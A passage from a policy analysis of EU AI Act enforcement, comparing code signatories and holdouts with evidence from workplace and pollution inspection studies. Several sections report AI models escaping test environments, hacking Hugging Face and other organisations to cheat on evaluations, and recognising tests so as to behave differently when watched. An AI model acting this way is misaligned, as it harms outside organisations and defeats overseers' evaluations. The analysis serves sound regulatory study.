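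Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the White House commitments and the whole EU code, and their average White House score is 68%. Meta, which refused the EU code, scored 67%, the same as Amazon. This rough comparison doesn't support the idea that Meta refused because it had an unusually poor record of keeping earlier promises. It also can't show what signing the EU code achieved, because the scoring ended before the EU published the code.

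### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

Suppose researchers rated the safety of eleven leading Western developers next year and Meta, the only one to refuse the whole code, came last. Even if refusing had nothing to do with safety, Meta would have a one in eleven chance of coming last, or about 9%. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5% before they treat a result as more than luck, so even the worst possible result for Meta would not meet that standard.

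If xAI also counted as a holdout and the two companies took the bottom two places, the probability of that happening by luck would fall to one in 55. Luck would then be a less plausible explanation, but the result still would not show that signing makes companies safer. A company that dislikes outside interference might both refuse codes and spend less on testing, and one that already follows most of a code has less reason to refuse it. It would also be odd to treat xAI as a holdout when comparing safety, because it signed the safety chapter.

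Comparing signatories before and after they signed is also unreliable, because most developers would probably be doing more safety testing now than in 2025 even if the EU had never written a code. The AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign, and models have become far more capable since then. Studies of 33/50 covered hundreds of companies, with a common measure of pollution and records from before the programme began, and their estimates still ranged from no effect to a cut of more than 45%.

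xAI's split decision might be slightly more informative than a comparison between companies. If its safety work improved after it signed that chapter, while its documentation and copyright practices did not, a general explanation such as a bigger budget would be less convincing. It could still have signed the safety chapter because it had already planned the work.

To get better evidence, the AI Office would need to collect the same information from signatories and holdouts, starting as early as possible. OSHA did not collect the data it needed early enough. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), by the US government's auditor, GAO, found that managers and workers at nine participating workplaces credited OSHA's voluntary programmes with reducing injuries, but that OSHA lacked the data to judge whether the programmes were effective. In one programme, participants had set their own goals, which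 were hard to measure. OSHA was nevertheless planning to expand the Voluntary Protection Program from about 1,000 workplaces to 8,000. The EU code carries a similar risk because each signatory writes its own safety framework. The AI Office could reduce that risk by asking every developer the same few questions about each new model, such as how long outside testers had access before release and which of the problems they found remained unfixed.

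## Does heavier inspection change the companies inspected?

Some companies will refuse to sign a safety code whatever the regulator threatens. Inspecting them more heavily is still useful if it makes them safer. Otherwise, it burdens them only to encourage other companies to sign.

In most of the best studies of workplaces and polluting companies, a visit from an inspector improved the company's later conduct. Letters warning that an inspector might come had no detectable effect on safety or compliance. Extra visits can also do less than hoped when the regulator sends inspectors to the wrong plants, as happened in India. None of the regulators in these studies chose companies for refusing to sign a voluntary code, so the results apply only partly to AI.

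### What a visit to a workplace achieves

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. California's workplace regulator has to choose some of its inspections at random, which avoids this problem. Levine and his colleagues Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but did not. In the four years after the visit, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injuries cost 26% less in workers' compensation.

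The cost of injuries fell proportionately more than their number, which would be surprising if employers had merely stopped reporting sprains and cuts rather than preventing injuries. Levine told Congress that the inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. The study covers only one state and a few hundred inspections, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 9.4%.

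The same three researchers later found almost the same effect in Site-Specific Targeting, a federal programme in which OSHA inspected the workplaces with the highest injury rates. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the research, puts those rates at two to four times the national average. OSHA allocated some of the inspections by lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This implies that a typical workplace in the programme could expect about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. Because injuries were so common, OSHA could use them as a good measure of danger, and the researchers could count them to estimate the effect of inspections.

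Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection, and found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those instead. Inspecting the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well. This second method is simpler because the regulator has to predict only injuries, not how each employer will respond to an inspection.

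### Warning letters

The Commission's threat resembles a warning letter more than an inspection, at least until the extra requests arrive. OSHA tested the two separately in 2011. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) covers 2,520 workplaces with high injury rates. OSHA randomly assigned 840 of them to get a warning letter and another 840 to get both a letter and an inspection. The rest were to get neither. The table shows the number of serious cases per 100 full-time workers afterwards, and the share of follow-up inspections that found a violation.

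| What OSHA assigned | Injury rate | Injury rate in control group | Violation found | Violation found in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 6.46 | 6.52 | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| Letter and inspection | 5.92 | 6.39 | 65.6% | 65.1% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The letter seems to have had no effect. Inspection was associated with a 7.4% lower injury rate, but the margin of error runs from a 25% fall to a 10% rise. That range includes the 9% fall that Johnson and colleagues found in the same programme, so the two studies don't really conflict. The trial was too small to detect an effect of that size.

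The trial also went badly wrong. OSHA publishes a list of employers that receive warning letters, which safety consultants and equipment sellers use to find customers, and it mistakenly included most of the control group. In the part of the trial that tested letters alone, 84% of the control workplaces appeared on the list, compared with 86% of those meant to be on it. The only remaining difference was the physical letter, and OSHA kept no record of whether the letters had arrived. About 70% of these workplaces had received such letters in earlier years, and 17% had received at least six, so the trial tested the effect of one more warning on employers that were mostly used to them.

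In the inspection part, only 73% of the workplaces assigned an inspection under the programme got one. OSHA then cancelled the survey that was to measure injuries, so the researchers relied on records collected at follow-up inspections. Half of the control group was never on the list for those inspections. Injury figures were missing for 71% of the control workplaces and 47% of the others. Peto and colleagues adjusted for this, but they acknowledge that nobody can test whether the adjustment worked.

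Juras and colleagues found a small rise in requests for safety consultations in the same lottery. A letter may therefore prompt a few small employers to ask for help, but the trial cannot show whether their workplaces became safer.

A Norwegian experiment avoided most of these difficulties. In 2007 Norway's environmental regulator began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, which it had largely ignored until then. It had a list of about 2,000 companies importing from Asia and knew little about any of them, so it chose at random whom to warn and whom to audit. In the warning letter, it reminded companies of their duties and told them that audits would increase. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, found violations at 41% of the audited companies that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not.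 This is the opposite of what an effective letter would produce, though the gap could easily be due to chance.

This was a much fairer test than OSHA's, because the warning was new and the regulator did start auditing within months. But some companies may not have read the letter or believed it, and like the Commission's warning, it didn't include the probability of an audit. Precise threats seem to work slightly better. Telle cites a Danish experiment in which the tax authority told people that their chance of an audit was 50% or 100%. They reported more income, but the effect was surprisingly small.

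Telle attributes the letter's failure to the way Norwegian inspectors normally respond to a violation: they issue a warning, and punish only companies that then fail to fix it. A company that expects a second chance loses little by waiting until it is caught. This is a difficulty for responsive regulation, in which regulators start with persuasion. Telle names Braithwaite among the defenders of such a policy, and objects that it cannot deter violations that nobody detects. If the AI Office always begins with a friendly conversation, a company that refuses to sign could reasonably put off expensive safety work until then.

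### What companies leave out when they inspect themselves

The Norwegian audits did change behaviour. Of the companies that the regulator had audited the year before, 26% had a violation, compared with 41% of those it had not audited. The regulator had again chosen the companies at random, so the audits are the most likely cause of the difference.

On-site audits found violations at 54% of companies, and self-audits at 30%. In an on-site audit, an official visited the company and filled in a form. In a self-audit, the company filled in the same form and posted it. Companies were assigned to the two kinds of audit at random, so about the same share of each group should have been breaking the rules. The self-audits therefore missed more than two in five of the offenders that a visit would have caught. Telle notes that some companies may have misunderstood the rules rather than hidden violations.

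On-site audits also lowered the chance of a violation the next year by 28 percentage points, compared with 12 for self-audits. Some of the measured reduction may not be real, because 420 of the 534 audits were self-audits, and a company that has been audited once may have learned which answers cause trouble. When Telle adjusts for the type of the later audit, the overall effect falls only from 15 points to 13, but this adjustment cannot rule out the problem. The regulator also recorded only whether a company had a violation, not how serious it was.

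A request for information from the AI Office is more like a self-audit than a visit, because the company writes the answers, while an evaluation of the model is more like a visit. Since written requests normally come before evaluations, a company that refuses to sign will probably first face the kind of scrutiny that worked less well in Norway. The requests may still help, since even the self-audits seem to have made companies look at their own products. Fines for misleading answers should also encourage honesty, if the AI Office can detect them.

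Telle suggests having an independent third party approve a company's self-audit, as accountants do with financial statements. For AI, this would be cheaper than sending officials to every developer. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

### Why twice as many inspections achieved so little in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that more inspection may do little to improve compliance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. These plants complied only slightly more than the others, although an earlier version of the paper reports that they were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards.

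Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The experiment required the regulator to assign them at random, and these found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves. When officials could choose, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

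The officials achieved this despite poor information about each plant's emissions, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The factor of three comes from a model of how plants and officials behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It also depends on how much plants differ, because choosing carefully among equally dirty plants would have gained nothing.

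Random workplace inspections did work in California. An inspector there who finds an unguarded machine can usually get it fixed, and most workplaces presumably have a similar hazard. In Gujarat, much of the possible benefit lay in cleaning up a small number of very dirty plants, which can require expensive equipment. Random visits are more useful when hazards are common and cheap to fix. It is not obvious which case an AI developer resembles, because missing documentation is like the unguarded machine, while a model that can help someone build a weapon is more like the dirty plant.

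### What happens the second time

Good targeting doesn't help much if a company can ignore what the inspector finds. American air pollution enforcement makes ignoring the findings progressively more expensive. The EPA treats plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problems. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied how well this works in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, using data on 107,705 plants between 2007 and 2013.

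| Plant's status | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Ordinary violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

One of the plants was a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. The EPA classified it as a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another minor release, similar to an earlier one, and was fined twice as much because of its new status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring. In general, high priority violators made such investments in 17.5% of quarters and ordinary violators in 4.9%. That comparison alone is weak evidence that heavier scrutiny leads plants to invest, since plants with worse problems have more to fix.

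To estimate the effect of escalation itself, Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the fines and scrutiny it expects. They then simulated a system that fined all violators equally. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rose by 164%, from $1.5 million to $4.0 million per plant per quarter. Keeping the damage at its original level would have taken 519% more in fines. These results support Harrington's idea that a regulator gets more from its penalties by saving the heavy ones for repeat offenders.

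However, the simulation removed the escalating fines and any other cost to a plant of carrying the high priority label, but it did not test closer inspection. The researchers acknowledge that their method did not let them vary the inspection policy. They also had to assume that plants correctly judge how the regulator will treat them, and had only rough data on pollution. The 164% is therefore evidence for escalating penalties, and only indirectly for escalating scrutiny.

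In another of their simulations, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only 3.3%, because the existing gap in fines was already wide enough to change the behavior of most plants that would respond. If AI companies respond similarly, sending holdouts moderately more requests than signatories might achieve most of what sending them far more would.

The Norwegian evidence is also consistent with this. Nyborg and Telle (2004) report in *A dissolving paradox* that companies committed many minor environmental violations, for which enforcement was lax, but fewer serious ones, for which the threat of punishment was credible. American and Norwegian regulators are both lenient at first. Compliance seems to depend on whether a company believes that a second or more serious offence will be treated differently.

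A plant leaves high priority status only after it has resolved all its outstanding violations, including those too minor to have put it there. A company can sign the code without making any such repairs.

### Choosing by risk or by refusal

OSHA chose workplaces to inspect by their injury rates, the EPA by past violations, and the officials in Gujarat by how much they expected a plant to pollute. Each of these criteria is at least a rough guide to where the harm is. The Commission has said it may send extra requests to companies because they have not signed, but nobody has shown that refusing to sign predicts unsafe models.

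If refusal to sign is unrelated to risk, inspecting holdouts improves safety no more than inspecting companies at random. In the Gujarat simulation, random selection lost two-thirds of the possible benefit. Leading AI developers may differ less from one another than Gujarat's plants did, which would make the loss smaller. Even then, inspecting careful holdouts would leave the AI Office less time to inspect careless signatories.

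Supporters of the threat can answer that extra inspections may improve the companies that refuse to sign, but also give other companies a reason to sign, so the regulator has to inspect those that refuse whether or not they are dangerous. But if companies sign and change little, the AI Office will have gained only signatures from inspections that could have prevented harm elsewhere.

The Commission's own reason is that its officials know less about companies that refuse to sign, which is a better argument for looking at those companies first. It would justify a thorough first examination of a company like Meta, and officials should then use the results to decide how often to return.

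Past harm is a poor guide to which AI companies to inspect, though, and it has limits even in workplace safety. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, argues in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that choosing by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many companies that are fully compliant. It also misses dangerous companies whose injury rates are low because they report inaccurately or because their hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly. An AI developer whose model could cause a catastrophe would likewise have a clean record until the catastrophe happened.

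The AI Office would have to rely on signs of danger that appear earlier. The most obvious is a model's capabilities, for which the Act already uses computing power as a rough substitute. Others would be a company's history of late or incomplete answers and its failure to report serious incidents. The researchers quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform planned to test whether financial trouble is a warning sign in workplaces. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a release date brought forward, or several safety staff leaving at once. Nobody has tested whether these signs predict anything, but they seem at least as plausible as a company's failure to sign the code.

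The AI Office also has less need than OSHA to choose which companies to inspect, because there are so few leading developers that it can look at all of them. Deciding which of a company's models to examine, and for which dangers, is harder, and knowing whether the company has signed the code helps little with that.

### What an AI inspector can measure

The workplace studies could detect the effect of inspections only because injuries were common. Suppose, for illustration, that AI models caused ten serious incidents a year across the industry, and that inspections cut this by 9%, as they did at American workplaces. That would prevent about one incident a year, while luck alone would often move the yearly total by three. Researchers would need roughly 90 years of records from before the inspections began, and another 90 from afterwards, to have even a 50% chance of telling the improvement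 from luck.

Nuclear power has a similar problem. Telle cites a study by Feinstein that found no sign that safety audits by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission improved plants' later compliance. That doesn't prove the audits were useless, but the benefits of nuclear inspection are hard to demonstrate, so they are a weak reason to expect AI inspection to work.

When a regulator can't measure harm, it tends to measure procedures. An earlier Norwegian study, Telle's *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* (2009), found that the threat of inspection had no effect on plants' emissions. The regulator had concentrated more on how plants ran their environmental work than on what they emitted. A preliminary version of the study had found that where inspection was more likely, plants had fewer violations but higher emissions. The study didn't assign inspections at random, so it is weaker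 evidence than Telle's later experiment. But the result is plausible, because a manager who expects questions about procedures will spend money on procedures.

The same could happen if the AI Office mostly asks for documents. A holdout facing many requests might hire more people to write risk assessments but no more to test models. Its answers would improve, and the AI Office might conclude that the scrutiny was working. Documents do matter when writing them forces a company to decide who can stop a release or what result would lead it to stop one, but an official can't tell from reading them whether anyone would act on them.

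Testing the model itself is better, but passing such a test proves less than passing a factory inspection. An inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, while an evaluator who fails to get dangerous help from a model knows only that those attempts failed. Someone with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt might succeed. Outside evaluations are therefore much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

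Evaluations have also become harder to interpret in 2025 and 2026, because leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with customers. A surprise visit can catch a factory that runs its filters only on inspection days, but an unannounced test doesn't help if the model can recognise the questions. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic or examine records of how people have used the model, but examining records requires the company's cooperation and raises privacy problems.

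Some hazards lie outside the model, such as theft of its weights. Questioning the model wouldn't show how well its developer protects against this, so someone would have to examine the company's computers and offices, as OSHA's inspectors examine a factory.

The lasting effect of a workplace inspection may not carry over to AI developers. A guard fitted to a machine keeps preventing injuries for years, which helps explain why Johnson and colleagues could measure benefits over five years. An AI developer replaces its leading model within months, so a flaw fixed in one model may return in the next. A lasting effect would require the company to change how it builds and tests all its models. Workplace inspectors often bring about this kind of change partly by teaching managers, who have seen far fewer factories than they have, but officials examining a frontier model will often know less about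 it than the company does.

The AI Office could find out whether its inspections work even with a dozen companies and hardly any incidents. It could randomly choose which subjects to examine at each company, rather than which companies to examine. It might examine one developer closely on cyberattacks and another on biological weapons, then give every developer's next model the same tests on both. If models improved more on the subjects that officials had examined, inspection would be the most likely reason. Ten developers and four subjects would give 40 comparisons instead of ten. The method would understate the benefit if a company examined on one subject also became more careful about the rest, and it would miss dangers that the tests can't detect. It would also require the AI Office to inspect signatories and holdouts in the same way.

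## Has the AI Office watched holdouts more closely?

Since its powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office is known to have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic most closely, and both have signed the whole code. The Commission hasn't named most of the companies it has questioned, so it may have pressed Meta or xAI just as hard. But officials have explained how they chose some of the companies, and they didn't cite refusal to sign as a reason. They seem to send formal requests when a company hasn't told them enough informally, and to ask the hardest questions of companies with the most advanced models or a recent incident.

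If other companies reach the same conclusion, the threat of closer scrutiny will give them less reason to sign, though the threat may still make them safer.

### The first requests

The AI Office spent a year talking to providers before it could compel them to answer. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says the AI Office may use its formal powers where talking is not enough, and that the talks would continue after August and perhaps intensify.

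Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was likely to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations during testing. Senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). When enforcement began, the Commission also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Either channel could bring in complaints about both signatories and holdouts.

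The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. In an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked some developers of the "most advanced" models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the companies. She said some providers did not receive the request because the Commission had already had a very close dialogue with them in recent months.

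The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies had either not published the form describing their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. The AI Act requires every provider to publish that information, so signatories as well as holdouts could have failed to do so.

It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety in August, because accounts of the requests differ. Euractiv applies the figure of more than 30 to copyright alone, while MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* applies it to safety and transparency requests together. Mätzler describes requests to general-purpose providers in general, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. If only developers of the most advanced models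 had to answer safety questions, the number was probably a handful.

### Questions for two signatories

The autumn requests had a more specific cause. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

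Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Euronews article, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), appeared on 14 October. That day, Virkkunen said in a Dublin speech that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, but she didn't name any company. Five days earlier, she had told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

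On 25 November, the European Commission itself named the two companies, confirming in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The scientific panel had contributed questions after its October meeting.

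The news site Rapporteur reported in November that the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is unclear whether the report describes a second round of questions or gives a fuller account of October's questions.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment, although some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models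 still in testing.

### How the AI Office seems to choose

The AI Office could be choosing companies for its requests because they refused to sign, because they told it too little, because they had an incident, or because their models are especially capable. Each explanation fits some of the requests better than others.

| Possible reason for a request | Safety requests, August | Copyright requests, August | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn |
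|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sign | Unknown, since the Commission didn't name the recipients | Unknown, for the same reason | Does not fit, since both signed |
| Telling the AI Office too little | Fits, since Virkkunen says close dialogue spared some providers | Fits, and is the reason Virkkunen gave | Fits, since the AI Office reportedly found their documents insufficient |
| Having an incident | Possible, since they followed weeks after the incidents | Does not fit | Fits |
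| Having a very capable model | Fits | Does not fit, since few of the 30 or more companies can have such models | Fits in part, since other developers also have very capable models |

Too little information is the only reason that fits all three. Capability and incidents seem to determine what the AI Office wants to know, and the quality of a company's informal answers seems to determine whether it makes a formal request. This is an inference from a few public statements, and officials may have had other, unstated reasons. But it fits the Commission's original explanation for treating holdouts differently, that it would know less about them.

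That OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories is weak evidence by itself, because nine of the eleven leading Western developers have signed the whole code, and two picked at random would both be signatories about 65% of the time. The reason for questioning them is more informative. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the companies received a formal request even though they had signed the code.

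It is harder to know how the AI Office would have treated a holdout after the same incident. If one of Meta's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the AI Office might have skipped the voluntary stage, asked for more detail, or moved to a formal investigation by October. Holdouts could face closer scrutiny of this kind without any sign of it so far, because the only two companies whose treatment is public both signed the code.

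Refusing to sign could also lead to more requests indirectly. According to Virkkunen, close dialogue with officials spared some providers a formal request in August. Signatories are probably more likely to have such dialogue, because they file safety frameworks and model reports that officials can discuss with them. A holdout could therefore get more requests even if nobody had singled it out for refusing. It could avoid them without signing by talking to the AI Office just as openly.

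The number of formal requests is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny. A holdout that gets one formal letter risks a fine if its answer is misleading, but a signatory that meets officials every fortnight may answer more questions and reveal more.

### The companies the Commission has not named

None of these accounts names Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer as having received a request. They may still have received one, because the Commission did not publish a list of the companies it contacted. According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission confirmed in August that it had been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity, but did not say whether they were among the 30 or more companies. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Meta may have received questions about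 safety, copyright, both or neither.

xAI is an interesting case because it refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, which cover much the same ground as the larger set of August requests. A request to xAI would fit a policy of questioning holdouts, but it would fit equally well if xAI had simply not published the training-data form. Virkkunen's remark that the safety requests went to companies around the world leaves room for Chinese developers, but doesn't show that any received one.

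Publishing the list would be of limited help because it would not show why the AI Office chose each recipient. If 20 of 30 recipients had not signed the code, the AI Office might have chosen them for refusing, or because they had ignored its informal questions, which companies that dislike the code are presumably more likely to do. A better test would compare a holdout with a signatory when both had published the form and answered every informal question. If only the holdout got a formal request, its refusal to sign would be the likely reason.

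A holdout might also receive no requests because it has released little in Europe since August 2025. It still has time to bring its older models into compliance, so the AI Office has fewer duties to ask about. A lack of requests therefore wouldn't show that the AI Office was ignoring its refusal to sign.

Secrecy also weakens the threat. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) argued in May that more companies would sign if the AI Office visibly treated signatories and holdouts differently. Meta would then have to choose between joining the code and facing heavier scrutiny. So far the public can see that two signatories are under pressure but can't compare their treatment with a holdout's. Companies probably know somewhat more, because a law firm that represents several providers can compare the requests they receive. But a developer deciding whether to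 sign still can't look up what consequences other companies have faced for refusing.

The Commission may have good reasons for keeping the names private. A request for information doesn't imply wrongdoing, but publicity could still harm the company that received it. The Commission could avoid this by publishing only how many requests went to signatories and how many to holdouts, although there are so few prominent holdouts that people might guess which ones received requests.

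### Thirty-six people

The AI Office also needs enough staff to carry out the threat. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September figure from the New York Times of about 40 people in the AI safety unit, which is probably the same unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, about four times as many.

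The number of models these people must supervise is uncertain. If the fourteen Western and Chinese developers discussed earlier each released four major models a year in Europe, there would be 56 new models annually and less than one member of staff for each. Four is only a guess, and some of those models would fall below the threshold for systemic risk. But developers keep updating their models, so the work doesn't end when a model is released.

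Workplace inspections give a rough idea of how much 36 people can do. In Maine, inspecting a large employer and writing the report could take six to nine inspectors six months. If a thorough examination of an AI developer needed as many people for as long, 36 people could form four to six teams and complete eight to twelve examinations a year. That is about one a year for each leading Western developer, if all 36 did no other work.

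Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would use up much of this capacity. If each took nine people, half the unit would be working on two signatories, and the other half would have to cover every other company. The AI Office could still examine Meta, because one holdout needs only one team, but it could not sustain heavy scrutiny of a dozen. Another serious incident at a signatory would require some of the same staff.

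Written requests let a small staff question more companies, since sending the same questions to 30 companies takes little more work than sending them to one. Reading and checking the answers takes much longer. The Scientific Panel can help with technical questions, as it did in the autumn, and the AI Office has appointed an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser. Critics still find the effort inadequate. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports.

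More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office depends on companies' own definitions of what is safe and what counts as a conclusive test. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted a refusal to carry out a dangerous request as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done it. This is cautious, but a company that counted refusals as failures would rate a model with the same behaviour as less dangerous. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to list the points where companies make such judgements and require them to explain each judgement.

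Officials can also check companies' claims themselves. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as how much computing power they use and how their models perform in tests. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Either proposal would require many more people, but would make the AI Office less reliant on written answers, which failed to reveal many offenders in the Norwegian audits.

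### If conduct matters more than signing

In these first months, signing did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic after their incidents, while talking openly to the AI Office seems to have spared some providers a request in August. A company that wants to avoid formal questions might therefore hope to get most of the benefit of signing by cooperating without signing. In the invented example given earlier, a holdout that expected only one more inquiry a year than a signatory would save money by staying out.

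Signing could still reduce a fine, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to learn by how much. If the Commission fines either of them and says how much it reduced the fine for following the code, other companies could weigh that reduction against the burden of signing.

Supporters of responsive regulation would find much to like in the same events. The AI Office began with conversation, then asked for documents, then made formal requests when it found the documents insufficient, and may now open investigations. This sequence is close to how the enforcement pyramid is supposed to work. The theory's main objection to the threat is that refusing an optional code is not misconduct. The AI Office's approach avoids that objection, because breaking into another organisation's computers is a much better reason for closer scrutiny than refusing to sign.

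This second reading seems more important for safety, because Short and Toffel found that companies keep their commitments more often when regulators watch them closely. If the investigations go ahead, every other signatory will learn that signing doesn't prevent the AI Office from investigating it. Fewer companies might then sign the code, but those that did would have more reason to follow it.

That benefit doesn't require an immediate fine. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of its rules for large online platforms taking effect in 2023, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but in Christoph's view they led platforms to take compliance more seriously. Opening formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would be about as fast.

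Choosing companies by incident could, however, discourage them from reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what their models had done, and seem to have drawn the closest scrutiny as a result. Hugging Face might have exposed the attack on its systems anyway, but some incidents have no outside victim who would notice. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a company has some room to decide what is serious, and it may interpret the duty narrowly if it expects every report to lead to an investigation. The AI Office could reduce this risk by being more lenient with companies that report promptly and fully than with those whose incidents it discovers by other means, regardless of which have signed the code.

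## Does pressure cause resentment and exit?

Critics of closer scrutiny for companies that refuse to sign argue that companies resent pressure presented as a choice, and respond by doing the minimum, fighting the regulator or leaving. Heavy-handed enforcement clearly offends companies, but whether they then behave worse is less certain, and seems to depend on how officials treat them and whether they accept the law's purpose. No leading AI developer appears to have withdrawn its signature from the EU code, and the best-known decisions to keep AI products out of Europe came before the code existed. Lobbying, backed by the US government, looks like a more serious risk than exit.

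### How pressure could backfire

The Commission tells companies that signing is voluntary but that refusing may bring more demands. A manager who believed the first statement may feel tricked by the second, whereas a plain order would at least have been honest. The AI Office also needs help that it can't easily compel, such as an early phone call about a strange test result. A resentful company can often withhold such help without breaking the law.

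One way this could happen is *crowding out*, economists' term for outside pressure displacing people's own reasons for doing something. Engineers who ran extra safety tests because they thought them worthwhile might run only the required ones once a regulator demands tests.

Companies may also object to how scrutiny is carried out. A developer could accept strict scrutiny but resent officials who ignore its explanations or question it about things they overlook at a rival. Fairer treatment should reduce this resentment even if the scrutiny remains as strict.

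Organised resistance doesn't require hurt feelings. A company with good lobbyists may simply calculate that changing a rule would be cheaper than following it.

The hardest case is a company that sees nothing wrong with the conduct the law forbids. It tends to regard even careful enforcement as illegitimate and may try to weaken the regulator. This is part of what the legal scholar Christine Parker calls the *compliance trap*.

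### Inspectors who go by the book

Resentment often starts when an inspector applies a rule where it makes little sense. *Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982) describes an American aluminium company with a good reputation for safety, even with a union safety officer and an OSHA official. OSHA inspectors visited its plants 30 to 50 times a year and issued about 225 citations a year. In one smelter, OSHA demanded a second exit from each lunchroom in case molten metal spilled into the corridor and started a fire, although nothing like that had happened in 15 years. The ten new doors would have cost $60,000, which the company's safety director wanted to spend on more likely dangers.

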